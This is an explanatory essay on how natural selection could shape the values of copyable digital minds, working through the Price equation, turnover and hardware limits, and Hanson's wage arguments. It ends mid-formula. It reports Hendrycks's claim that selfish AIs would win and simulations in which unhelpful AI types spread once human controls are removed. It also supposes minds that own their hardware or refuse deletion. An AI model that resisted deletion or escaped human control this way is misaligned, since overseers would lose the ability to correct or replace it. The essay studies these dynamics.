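# How strongly natural selection would act on the values of digital minds that reproduce by copying

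## What natural selection requires, and what it means to copy a mind

Natural selection is the process by which types that leave more offspring come to make up a larger share of a population. It applies to anything that varies, reproduces and passes on its differences, which could include digital minds as well as plants and animals. A digital mind is either an AI agent or an emulation, which is software that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Both exist as files, and anyone who has the file can copy it.

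Suppose a firm rents out two digital minds as accountants, equally good at the job. They differ in their values, meaning the lasting aims and preferences that guide what a mind does, as distinct from its skills and knowledge. The first cares about little besides getting the books right. The second also cares a great deal about animals and refuses to work for slaughterhouses, so customers order more copies of the first. After some rounds of copying, most of the firm's digital accountants have the first one's values, although no mind changed its values and nobody at the firm was trying to promote a particular attitude to animals.

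We need to know what natural selection requires, and what exactly a mind passes to its copy, before we can work out how strong this effect would be in a large population of such minds, how fast it would work, and whether it would ever stop.

### Lewontin's conditions, and how far a population meets them

The usual list of requirements comes from *The Units of Selection*, in which the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. First, individuals differ, as when some beetles in a wood are green and some brown. Second, the differences affect how many offspring they leave. Birds spot the green beetles on the bark and eat them, so the brown ones have more young. Third, parents that leave more offspring tend to have offspring that do the same, because brown beetles mostly have brown young. While all three hold, the population changes. The accountants also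 meet these requirements. Their values differ, customers order more copies of one than of the other, and a copy starts out with the values of its original.

Lewontin's 1970 version of the third principle requires fitness (success in leaving offspring) to correlate between parent and child. A 1985 version uses traits instead, which is more useful here because values are a trait. In that version, offspring resemble their parents, and any trait that satisfies the three principles "may be expected to evolve". *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a textbook chapter by the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, advises reading this as a conditional, meaning that Lewontin claimed only what follows if a population has these properties, not that any given population evolves.

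Natural selection doesn't require a particular mechanism of inheritance, so genes are optional. It doesn't require scarcity either. Lewontin gives the example of two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can eat. If one divides faster, its share of the population rises, though neither strain deprives the other of anything. Selection can also act on things that aren't alive. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments in which an enzyme copied strands of RNA. With a certain inhibitor in the tube, the ordinary strand took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0, so the ratio of mutant to ordinary strands doubled about every four minutes.

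Selection can act on values even if no mind wants to multiply. A digital mind's fitness is the expected number of copies it leaves that can go on to have copies of their own, compared with the rest of the population. A mind can be indifferent to copying and still have high fitness. A backup that nobody ever starts does not add to a mind's fitness. Fitness is also different from merit. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), which models programs that write their own successors, finds that the number of descendants a program has, not its usefulness, determines the course of evolution.

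Philosophers still argue over the edges of Lewontin's list. Most of the argument concerns drift, the chance rise and fall of types, according to *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026), which nonetheless treats the list as a generally accepted summary. A more serious limitation is that a population can meet the conditions strongly or just barely. For this reason Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a set of scales. O'Connor (2012), reviewing the book in *Philosophy of Science*, gives five of them:

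- how faithfully offspring inherit their parents' traits;
- how much variation there is;
- how much the members compete with one another;
- how smoothly fitness changes as traits change;
- how far differences in reproduction come from the individual's own character and not from its circumstances (a bolt of lightning is O'Connor's example of a circumstance).

Populations that score high are what Godfrey-Smith calls paradigm cases, and they can produce new and useful structures. In marginal populations, something like selection happens but builds little. Massimo Pigliucci's review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes some ways a population can fall short. If inheritance is too unreliable, errors undo whatever selection achieves. If small changes in a trait cause large and unpredictable jumps in fitness, selection can't improve the trait gradually. And if circumstances decide who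 reproduces, the share of each type mostly drifts. For example, if a firm copies one digital accountant more often because its server happens to be in a cheaper data centre, that accountant's values spread even though they didn't cause the copying.

O'Connor doubts that a single score can describe a whole population, since fidelity may be high for one trait and low for another. This matters in practice for digital minds, where the relevant fidelity is that of their values. Even if a program copies every bit of a file, the copy may act on different values once someone gives it new instructions.

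### The Price equation

To say how much a trait will change one needs some arithmetic, and the most general piece of it is an equation by George Price, an American who came to evolutionary theory after working as a chemist and a science journalist. In the form that Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it, slightly simplified, it reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is each parent's trait value, and Δz̄ is the change in the average trait value from one generation to the next. Relative fitness, w, is the number of copies a parent leaves divided by the average number. Δz is the difference between a parent's trait value and the average for its copies, and E means an average over all parents. The first term, the covariance of fitness with the trait, is selection, and it is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term is transmission, the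 change that comes from copies differing from their originals.

Each parent counts toward the next generation's average in proportion to the copies it leaves, so the new average is E(w(z + Δz)). Subtracting the old average, E(z), gives a change of E(wz) − E(z) + E(wΔz). Because w averages 1 by definition, the first two terms equal E(wz) − E(w)E(z), which is the covariance of w and z.

Suppose 50 out of 100 digital minds hold some value X. Those with X leave 1.2 copies each on average, and the others leave 0.8. Counting only the copies, the next generation has 60 minds with X and 40 without, so X's share has risen from 50% to 60%. The equation gives the same answer. If z is 1 for a mind that holds X and 0 for one that does not, the average of z is X's share, 0.5. The average of w times z is half of 1.2, or 0.6. Subtracting the product of their averages, 1 × 0.5, gives a selection term of 0.1.

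Suppose next that a tenth of the copies made from X's holders lose the value, perhaps because their new owners retrain them. Then 54 of the 60 copies keep X, and its share is 54%. In the equation, the transmission term is half of 1.2 × (−0.1), or −0.06, so the share rises by 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04. If one copy in six lost the value, the two terms would cancel and X would stay at 50%, even though its holders leave 50% more copies than the others.

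| | Selection | Transmission | X's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All copies keep X | +0.10 | 0 | 60% |
| One in ten loses X | +0.10 | −0.06 | 54% |
| One in six loses X | +0.10 | −0.10 | 50% |

The shares depend only on relative fitness. If every mind left ten times as many copies, 12 and 8 instead of 1.2 and 0.8, the shares would be the same. For the same reason, a trait that helps everyone equally does not spread. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* gives the example of a gene that saved its whole species from extinction, which would become no more common within the species.

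Yudkowsky's main concern is that selection cannot keep accumulating if heredity does not last. Companies compete, go bankrupt and occasionally spin off new companies, somewhat like evolving organisms, but a spin-off resembles its parent only loosely. If the resemblance is gone after four generations, no more than four generations' worth of selection can ever accumulate. Stars are a more extreme case. Those that explode early are rarer in the night sky, which is a kind of selection, but a star that burns longer does not make later stars burn longer.

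As Gardner acknowledges, the equation cannot predict anything by itself, because it is true by definition for any two generations. It divides change into two parts, but someone still has to find out why the holders of X leave 1.2 copies and what fraction of those copies keep X.

### What a copy contains

For the kind of AI agent used in 2026, that fraction depends on which of its parts someone copies. The largest part is the weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that turn an input into an output. The agent also receives written instructions at the start of each session, which describe what it is and how it should behave. Many agents also have a stored memory containing notes on earlier work, which the software around the model retrieves when they seem relevant.

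All three can carry values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the weights first acquire values from human writing, because people mostly write what their readers will find morally acceptable and a model picks up this pattern as it learns to predict text. Developers then adjust these values through further training. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) describes the values in the weights as a core of preferences, best thought of as a spread of likely responses. Which response appears also depends on the context and the model's reasoning at the time.

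A digital mind's instructions can state its values in plain words. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes an agent named Ada whose character comes from a document that its software loads into every session. The document lists eleven values, each with a note on how it can go wrong, and the underlying model, a version of Anthropic's Claude, has no changes to its weights. Values assigned through text are fairly stable in use, though not perfectly so. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) found that when models played characters with assigned values in simulated conversations, between 1.9% and 6.4% of the characters shifted position, depending on the model. The simulated population as a whole still differed from the intended one, leaning towards survival-oriented views in every model. The transmission term measures this kind of consistent lean.

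Memory is the part people most easily overlook. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored users' traits, such as impatience or thriftiness, in agents' memories and then gave the agents tasks to which those traits were irrelevant. All eight models chose worse tool settings, at rates between 0.38 and 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories. An experiment in Tallam's *Layered Mutability* (2026) bears more directly on inheritance. Tallam rewrote an agent's description of itself from careful to decisive, let it build up memories, and then restored the old description but kept the new memories. The original agent scored 2.0 for decisiveness, the rewritten one 7.0 and the restored one 5.4, so about two thirds of the change survived in memory alone. The test used only five tasks and one family of models, and it measured something closer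 to a working style than to a deep value. Still, an operator who copies an agent's weights and instructions but not its memory may be making a different mind.

A digital mind's weights, instructions and memories can be copied separately. Thousands of agents may run on the same weights and share any values in them, so selection among those agents can act only on differences in their instructions and memories. An operator can also keep the weights for their skill and write new values into the instructions, so that the skill spreads without the old values.

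It may be impossible, and would at least be difficult, to copy an emulation's skills without its values. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, but an emulation would have to record which neurons connect to which, how strongly, and what each was doing at the moment of copying. As far as anyone knows, the brain stores its values in the same connections as its memories, habits and skills. Anyone who copies an emulation of a good lawyer would therefore also copy that lawyer's politics, loyalties and fears. An emulation's values can spread because its skills are in demand, even if the values have nothing to do with those skills. The same is true of an AI agent if someone copies it whole.

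It is also not always obvious what counts as offspring. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) argues that two agents with identical memories may give identical answers about who they are, yet only the one with the proper authority continues the original; the other may be a replica or a descendant. That distinction matters to courts and owners, but selection requires only that the copy runs and can itself be copied. *How to Count AIs* (2026) raises the subtler case of goals that refer to whoever holds them. If a mind wants above all to keep itself running, its exact copy will want to keep itself running too, and the two may end up competing for the same machine. The value has still been passed on intact, just as a rabbit inherits the urge to save itself rather than its mother.

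### From Butler to Hendrycks

People began applying Darwin's ideas to machines soon after reading them. Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist, published the letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the name Cellarius in *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863. He proposed that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants, and predicted that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. He also noted that machines depended on people to reproduce, and would do so until their reproductive organs developed in some way that he admitted was hard to conceive. A program that can copy its own file partly supplies this missing means of reproduction.

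Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, expected that the reproduction of artificial organisms would be at least partly under conscious control, so that they could pass on what they had acquired during their lives, and that evolution would become extremely rapid as a result. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, credit the essay with foreseeing that control over this evolution might pass from people to the organisms.

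*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the fullest case that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, expects variation, with many different agents rather than a single dominant one, because an army, a company and a household want different things and because groups of varied systems make better decisions than one system alone. Heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention, doesn't require exact copying. Developers modify earlier versions, agents imitate other agents, and even those who train a model from scratch reuse data and designs that worked before. Agents will differ in fitness because people will more widely adopt those that are more accurate, cheaper or more adaptable. Hendrycks also concludes that selfish traits would win, but that is a separate claim and needs its own argument.

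An appendix states the conditions more strictly, following Godfrey-Smith's *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007). A trait must vary, it must covary with how much information individuals leave behind, and the trait itself must partly cause that covariance. The fear of dogs in the lawyer's emulation fails the last condition because it spreads without helping to cause that spread.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million AI models on Hugging Face, a public platform where developers adapt one another's models. One IBM model had 146 descendants, but only two of its eighteen direct offspring had offspring of their own. Models from the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, so there is heredity as well as unequal reproduction. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled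 their parent, because developers tend to change models quickly and in the same directions. The study covered traits such as licences, languages and tasks, which the researchers took from each model's public description, so it doesn't show whether values are inherited too.

Digital minds may also vary too little for selection to act on their values. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) argues that modern AI systems do not naturally have heritable variation, since many are single, monolithic models that cannot generate it. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) finds that existing models' stated values are rather similar, and that translating the questionnaire hardly changes a model's answers. If all the accountants care about the same things, selection cannot favor some values over others, however often customers order copies. Agents with their own instructions and memories probably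 differ more than their underlying models do, but how much more is an open question.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can satisfy Lewontin's conditions but deny that much follows. The conditions are minimal. Most computer viruses, for instance, reproduce at different rates but have no source of mutations, which makes them a marginal case on Godfrey-Smith's scales. AI developers also borrow improvements from one another's systems, which mixes the lines of descent. Hendrycks calls the risk a question of degree. Both sides therefore agree that the conditions can hold, but they disagree about how strongly selection would act and who or what would do the selecting.

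For minds that reproduce as files, the strength of selection depends a good deal on four features that distinguish copying from birth. First, the generation time, the average time between a mind's creation and the creation of its copies, can be minutes, compared with decades for people. Second, each copy takes few resources to make. Third, copy fidelity, the share of copies identical to their original in the respects that matter, can be very high. Fourth, copies are fully developed from the start. A copied accountant can take on clients as soon as it starts running, whereas a child needs years of feeding and teaching before it can do what its parents do.

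## How short generations and cheap copies change the speed of selection

Hendrycks argues his case without a model of how fast one kind of AI would displace another. The economist Tyler Cowen asked for one in a 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, since evolutionary biology has many such models. The simplest has two types of mind and a constant difference in how many copies they leave. We can use it to work out how much short generations could speed up selection, and why most of that speedup would disappear once the available computers were full.

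### Two types with a constant advantage

Let type A be the accountant that cares only about the books and type B the one that also cares about animals. Suppose A leaves 1% more copies than B in each generation. That 1% is A's selection advantage, written s. A's progress is easiest to follow through its odds, meaning A's share of the population divided by B's. If 20% of the accountants are A and 80% are B, A's odds are 0.25.

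In each generation B's numbers change by some factor, and A's change by the same factor times 1 + s. The odds therefore grow by a factor of 1 + s, whether the population as a whole is growing, shrinking or standing still. Taking logarithms turns this repeated multiplication into addition:

ln(odds after t generations) = ln(odds at the start) + t × ln(1 + s)

So the logarithm of the odds rises by ln(1 + s) every generation. In the earlier example of value X, s was 50% (1.2 copies against 0.8), and one generation raised the odds from 1 to 1.5.

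For A to go from 1% of the accountants to 99%, its odds must rise from 1/99 to 99, a 9,801-fold increase. If the odds grow by a factor of 1.01 each generation, this takes ln(9,801)/ln(1.01) = 9.19/0.00995, or 924 generations. At 28 years a generation, roughly the human figure, that is about 26,000 years. Digital minds would need 2.5 years if a generation took one day, and 39 days if it took one hour.

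| A's advantage per generation | Generations from 1% to 99% | At 28 years each | At one day each | At one hour each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,195 | 257,000 years | 25 years | 1 year |
| 1% | 924 | 26,000 years | 2.5 years | 39 days |
| 10% | 96 | 2,700 years | 3 months | 4 days |
| 50% | 23 | 640 years | 23 days | 1 day |

A new type will usually start far below 1%. If A began as one accountant in a million, it would need another 927 generations to reach 1%, and for nearly all of that time it would be too rare for anyone counting accountants to notice.

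Microbiologists measure selection with the same formula. In *Mixed Wolbachia infections resolve rapidly during in vitro evolution*, researchers grew two strains of a bacterium inside fruit-fly cells and plotted the logarithm of the odds against time. The slope of the line gave the strains' relative fitness.

The advantage is unlikely to stay constant outside a laboratory. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, let it vary by adding random failures that affect a whole lineage (all the copies descended from one original) at once. The logarithm of the ratio between two types then fluctuates, but in the long run it still rises at a steady average rate. The fluctuations grow only with the square root of the number of generations, so they become smaller relative to the total rise as generations pass.

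### Selection per generation and selection per year

The number of generations is 924 in every column of the table because faster copying increases the amount of selection per year but not per generation.

Even specialists confuse measures of selection. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, looked at nine studies of mutations and found that six reported only the ratio of two growth rates, which isn't enough to calculate the strength of selection per generation or per hour. The ratio also overstates the faster type's advantage. If A's growth rate is 1% higher than B's, A completes 1.01 doublings while B completes one, so A's numbers rise by only 0.7% relative to B's.

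Shorter generations might also change s, depending on where A's advantage comes from. If customers are slightly more likely to choose A each time they order a new copy, s stays at 1% per generation, and ordering twice as often makes selection twice as fast. But if A gains because slightly fewer of its clients leave over a year, its advantage remains 1% a year however often it is copied. With hourly copying, s would then be about one part in a million per generation, and A would still need 924 years. An estimate of relative fitness therefore means little without the interval it covers, as *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* explains for microbes.

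Many values may be of the slow kind. A dislike of working for slaughterhouses costs B nothing until a slaughterhouse calls.

Having to find out which mind is better before copying it may also slow selection. A firm can copy a digital accountant in a minute, but it may have to wait until the end of the tax year to learn which accountants' returns the authorities rejected. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao consider an agent that tries out several variants of itself in each generation. If it can test them side by side, extra variants don't lengthen the generation. If it must test them one after another, each extra variant adds time, and the number of variants that gives the most adaptation per generation no longer gives the most per hour.

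For these reasons, a population with much shorter generations than ours could still change slowly in calendar time. Lo and Zhao's model of coevolution assumes 50 AI generations per human generation, or a new AI generation about every seven months. They simulated AI types that differ in how much they do for people, starting from a mix that human controls had produced, and then removed the controls. The median time for the population to come close to the mix that selection then favored ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations across the three cases they ran, or 12 to 45 human generations. Selection changes the population faster when the disadvantage is larger. If a type makes 5% fewer copies per generation because it helps people, and gains nothing in return, its numbers relative to its rivals fall to about 8% of their former level within one human generation, because 0.95 to the 50th power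 is 0.077.

### Copies need hardware

The 39-day figure assumes that every new copy has a computer to run on. According to *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026), duplicating a model's weights takes only as much computing as copying a file, while a model that reproduces by teaching a successor needs days of processor time. But each copy then occupies a computer for as long as it runs.

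Suppose a firm starts with one copy of A and one of B, and lets both multiply until about a billion copies of each fill its machines. This takes about 30 doublings, since 2^30 is about a billion. If A's numbers grow 1% faster, A doubles 30.3 times while B doubles 30 times. A then has about 1.23 (2^0.3) copies for each copy of B, and its share has risen from 50% to about 55%.

This result is the same whether a doubling takes a minute or a month. Faster copying only fills the machines sooner.

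A higher ceiling does not change much either, because each doubling uses up as much space as all the earlier ones together. If A and B could keep copying until there were as many copies as atoms in the visible universe, about 10^80, A would make up about 86% of them. For A to go from 1% to 99% of the population through growth alone, with the same 1% edge in growth rate, the population would have to grow by a factor of about 10^401.

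A head start matters more than a small growth advantage in so short an expansion. If A's first copy starts running one doubling before B's and both grow at the same rate, A will have two thirds of the population. B would have to grow 1% faster than A for 100 doublings to catch up. So when growth rates are similar, most of the minds that fill the hardware will have the values of whichever minds people copied first. A large difference in growth rate can outweigh a head start. A type that doubles twice as often as its rival would have a billion copies by the time the rival had about 33,000.

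Chevin simulated what happens as a population fills up. Two types grow by 8% and 9% per step towards the same limit of 100,000. The faster type's share grows while there is room, but its advantage falls to zero as the population approaches the limit, and the shares stop changing. The advantage persists if the faster type can also fit more individuals into the same space, as a digital mind could if it did the same work with half the memory.

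### Turnover once the machines are full

The argument that self-copying machines would run out of room before selection could have much effect goes back to a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky. Perry Metzger had predicted that natural selection would continue as long as resources were limited and competitors could pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky replied that selection also requires a substantial part of the population to keep dying to make room for new members.

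Yudkowsky's example is "grey goo", an imagined swarm of microscopic machines that turn everything they touch into copies of themselves. They would use up the Earth in a few generations. Their material would be as stable as diamond, so they would rarely need replacing, and less than one more generation might pass before the Sun died.

Yudkowsky measures fractions of a generation by the share of the population that is newly created. If an operator replaces a tenth of its digital minds, a tenth of a generation has passed. The share replaced in a given period is the turnover. In a population that has no room to grow, turnover determines how quickly generations pass, however fast copying is.

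Suppose the firm deletes a fraction d of its accountants at random each year and replaces them with new copies, and A again gets 1% more new copies per existing copy than B. Only a fraction d of the places is open to competition, so the logarithm of A's odds rises by about d × s a year instead of s.

| Turnover | Time for A to go from 1% to 99%, with s = 1% |
|---|---|
| All copies every hour | 39 days |
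| All copies every month | 77 years |
| All copies every 14 months | about 1,080 years |
| One copy in 10 every year | about 9,200 years |
| One copy in 100 every year | about 92,000 years |
| No deletions and no new machines | never |

A human population would need 26,000 years. If the firm replaced fewer than one in 28 of its accountants each year, selection among the firm's accountants would be slower than among people, even if making a copy took only a second.

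The researchers split the fruit-fly cell cultures every week, which limited the number of cells and kept resources plentiful, so the bacteria inside the cells had a steady turnover. Without something like this, such an experiment soon stalls.

A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay objects that a single round of selection can be enough to matter. If one self-copying machine has lost the switch that stops it from copying, its descendants could overrun everything without evolving any new complex trait. The objection is fair, but the arithmetic still holds for Yudkowsky's question, which was whether evolution could build complicated machinery. That takes a great many rounds. A value that some minds already hold needs far fewer rounds to spread, and very few if its advantage is large. With a 50% advantage and the whole population replaced every year, A would rise from 1% to 99% in 23 years.

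### How long models and agents last

Room for new copies opens up when somebody deletes a copy, adds machines or replaces an old model with a newer one. Adding machines alone produces only slow selection. If capacity doubled every year and nobody deleted anything, a type that grew 1% faster than the rest would take about 1,300 years to go from 1% to 99% of the population.

Better software can also make room for more copies. Sreenivasa (2026), in *Held While Waiting*, measured AI agents on commercial cloud services, where each conversation reserves its own small virtual computer, called an environment. The agents spent nearly all their time waiting for the model's replies, so 1,000 environments together did only as much work as 2 to 15 processor cores can do. In a simulation, letting 64 conversations share an environment cut the number of environments by a factor of 59. If environments were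 the only limit, that would allow about six more doublings, enough to take A from 50% to 51%.

Single runs of today's agents are short. In Sreenivasa's customer-service tests, conversations lasted 33 seconds on average. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the programming agent Claude Code works for a median of about 45 seconds before it stops or someone interrupts it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Longer runs are possible. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work on tasks for between about a minute and 60 hours.

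Each new conversation with a customer normally starts from the stored weights and instructions. The agent that served the last customer leaves no copies unless someone saves what changed in it, such as its memory. So although 924 conversations of 33 seconds each would take only eight and a half hours, they would not normally count as 924 generations. Suppose customers choose agent A 1% more often than agent B for each new conversation. A's share settles at about 50.2% and stays there, because serving more customers does not bring A extra ones. An advantage compounds only if successful copies become the originals for further copies, or if customers tend to order whatever is already common.

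The weights behind these conversations last much longer. Most of the models that Anthropic retired in 2026 had lasted 12 to 16 months, but Claude 3 Opus lasted 22 months and Claude 3 Haiku 25. These figures run from the date in each model's name to the retirement date in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, after 16 months, GPT-5.1 in April 2027, after nearly 17, and an August 2024 version of GPT-4o in January 2027, after 29.

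If each retirement counted as a full generation of 14 months, a type with a 50% advantage would need about 26 years to go from 1% to 99%. Even this estimate overstates selection, because a new model is not a copy of the old one and its developers can give it different values.

Running costs explain much of this turnover. Anthropic retires old models to free capacity for new ones. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave each of their agents tasks totalling more than 600 requested hours. The runs cost about $3,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $12,000 for GPT-6 Astra at list prices, or roughly $5 and $20 an hour. Nearly all of an agent's cost is for the model's replies. Sreenivasa calculates that hosting it adds only a few per cent.

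### Minds that need not die

Selection among digital minds can be slower than in biology, even though copying is much faster, because digital minds could live indefinitely. Animals and plants make room for their successors by ageing and dying, but software does not age, and a file can outlast any machine that runs it. If the people who run digital minds never delete them, or if the minds own their machines and refuse to give them up, there may be hardly any room for new copies to compete for. An emulation of a person would probably not want to be deleted, and a court might side with it.

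A small version of this already happens on cloud services. The service that Sreenivasa tested keeps a finished conversation's environment for another 15 minutes unless the customer's software closes the conversation. Without that step, the same traffic ties up 28 times as many environments. An account is limited to 5,000 active sessions, or 2,500 in most regions, so agents with nothing left to do can keep new ones from starting.

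Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, partly because many of them were fond of it. The company would like to do the same for every model, but the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It stores the weights of the others, so unlike an extinct animal, a retired model can come back unchanged whenever somebody pays to run it.

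Competition for hardware restores selection when digital minds must earn enough to cover their running costs. At $20 an hour, one agent running without a break would cost about $175,000 a year. Whoever pays for it has a reason to replace it as soon as another agent could earn more with the same money. This can happen even if agents don't age. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, for instance, a program's fitness is the amount of computing resources that people allot to its descendants. People reallocate the resources in every generation, so old programs never keep them.

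A mind that owns its machine and can pay for its own electricity escapes this pressure, but its values can still become rare. If everyone else's hardware doubles ten times while the hardware of such minds doesn't grow, their share of the total falls about a thousandfold, even if none of them is deleted.

Accidents also make room for new copies. Copies of one lineage often share weights and machines, so a single fault can stop them all, and the next mix of values depends on which copies people restart. Lo and Zhao simulated six AI types, with people restarting only the agents that had been helping them. The type that never helped grew fastest until the first failure, when it disappeared.

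## Reproduction without a tradeoff between the number and the quality of offspring

A digital mind that finds an available machine can make a copy as capable as itself. Animals can't do this, because a mother can't give the same resources to two offspring. Tuna lay tiny eggs while sharks produce large young, as stated in the full title of *The shark-tuna dichotomy*. *Interspecific Interactions and the Scope for Parent-Offspring Conflict*, a study of burying beetles, lists mammals, birds, plants, crustaceans and humans among the groups in which parents with more offspring tend to have smaller ones. This tradeoff limits how far one animal can out-reproduce another. Copying removes most of that limit, though the cost of computing restores some of it.

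### How animals and families divide a budget

Biologists usually describe the tradeoff with a model that Smith and Fretwell published in 1974. A parent has an amount R of some resource, such as food, and gives x to each offspring, so it has R/x offspring. Each survives with probability f(x). *Maternal effects on offspring size and number in mosquitofish, Gambusia holbrooki* explains that the model assumes diminishing returns, so each extra bit of food improves an offspring's chance of survival less than the bit before.

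The number of survivors is R × f(x)/x, which is largest where f'(x) = f(x)/x. To get the most survivors, the parent should keep feeding each offspring until the last bit of food adds only as much to its chance of survival as the average bit has.

Suppose R is 100 and f(x) = 1 − 1/x, so that an offspring that gets one unit of food or less always dies.

| Food for each offspring | Offspring | Chance of survival | Survivors |
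|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 80 | 20% | 16 |
| 2 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 4 | 25 | 75% | about 19 |
| 10 | 10 | 90% | 9 |

The best amount is 2, and it stays at 2 if the parent has twice as much food. A parent that gathers 5% more food will therefore leave 5% more young, each the same size as before.

Economists have a similar model for human families. Becker and Lewis (1974), in *Interaction between Quantity and Quality of Children*, suppose that parents choose a number of children, n, and a quality, q, which is the same for all of them and covers things like schooling. The family's budget is

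I = nqπ + yπ_y

where I is income, π is the price of one unit of quality for one child, and yπ_y is spending on everything else. One more child costs qπ, so children are more expensive for parents who want a lot of schooling for each. One more unit of quality costs nπ, because every child must have it. This can explain why richer families sometimes have fewer children. With more money they choose better schools, and the better schools raise the price of another child.

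Galor and Moav (2002), in *Natural Selection and the Origin of Economic Growth*, added selection to this kind of model. Some parents in their model care more about the quality of their children and others more about the number, and children inherit the preference. While everyone is poor, selection favors the parents who care more about quality. Poor parents must spend most of their time earning enough to survive and can give their children only what is left. People whose parents invested in them earn more, so they have more time left over and can raise more children, even though each child takes longer. Once incomes are high enough, earning more no longer increases the share of time that parents give to their children, and selection favors the parents who care more about number.

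In *Evolution and the Industrial Revolution*, Moav calls the original idea highly speculative but thinks later evidence supports it. For instance, Galor and Klemp used data from 17th- and 18th-century Quebec and found that, before birth rates fell, people with below-median fertility had greater long-run reproductive success.

If the theory is right, people care about raising their children partly because badly prepared children left fewer descendants. A copy needs no raising, so this kind of care gives no such advantage to minds that reproduce by copying.

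### What limits the number of copies

In Smith and Fretwell's model, an offspring's prospects improve gradually as the parent devotes more resources to it. For a copied mind, the improvement comes in one step. The copy doesn't run at all until it has enough memory, and then it can do everything its original can. In *If Uploads Come First*, an essay about emulations, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) concluded that the main limits on reproduction would then be economic and political, since someone must be willing to pay for the copy and others must not prevent it.

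Copies that earn more than they cost can fund the making of more copies. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) note in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that people can keep building hardware for digital minds as long as its output covers the cost of making it. A mind's fitness therefore depends on what its copies earn, minus what they cost to run.

This can turn a small difference in ability into a very large difference in fitness. Suppose accountants A and B each cost $20 an hour to run, and A earns $22 an hour while B earns $21. A is not quite 5% better at making money, but its surplus is $2 an hour and B's is $1, so if each lineage spends its surplus on machines for new copies, A's grows twice as fast. In Smith and Fretwell's model, a 5% advantage would give a parent only 5% more young. Fees also fall as the number of accountants rises. Once they have fallen by 5%, A still earns $20.90, but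 B earns $19.95 and loses money on every copy.

The effect depends on thin margins. If A earned $220 an hour and B $210, with the same running cost of $20, their surpluses would be $200 and $190, only about 5% apart, like their earnings.

A human accountant who is slightly better than the rest cannot take over the profession, because one person has time to serve only a small share of the clients. The accountant also cannot have enough children to make much difference. Even the Hutterites, a North American religious community that Hanson gives as an example of exceptional fertility, averaged only nine children per family for a century. The best digital accountant could be copied to serve every client who wanted it, which might leave the second best with no clients.

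### Hanson's argument about wages

In his essay, Hanson illustrates the consequences with an emulated contract lawyer. Suppose she doesn't care whether there are more people like her, and somebody offers to pay for a copy. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living on a lawyer's wages. If wages are high enough, she would agree even if the copy had to borrow the money for its own computer and repay it. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, so she keeps agreeing to copies until wages have fallen to the lowest income she thinks worth living on.

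Other lawyers may find copying themselves horrible, but a few willing lawyers are enough to push wages down, provided there are too many of them to agree to keep wages high. Pay for contract law falls to about the lowest amount that any capable and willing lawyer will accept. Many of the previous lawyers lose their work, although there are now more lawyers in total, a large share of whom are copies of one woman.

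In *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy of emulations, Hanson (2016) expects nearly all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware by the time people have scanned 1,000 human brains and found 1,000 useful adjustments to them. Most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive lineages, each of which might have billions or even trillions of members, according to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*. If the originals are 1,000 people out of eight billion, or one in eight million, the choice of originals could change the population's average values more than many later rounds of copying would.

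Rare talent would also stop earning high wages. According to a passage from the book reprinted by Econlib, the most skilled emulations can be as plentiful as any others. If lawyers now earn more than janitors because fewer people can do legal work, an economy of emulations would employ more lawyers and fewer janitors.

The same passage states two premises, that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves and that they haven't organized to avoid competing. A third is that the number of workers grows faster than whatever they work with. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses a standard formula to argue that AI could push human wages below subsistence, and the formula applies to copies too:

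Y = A L^a K^b

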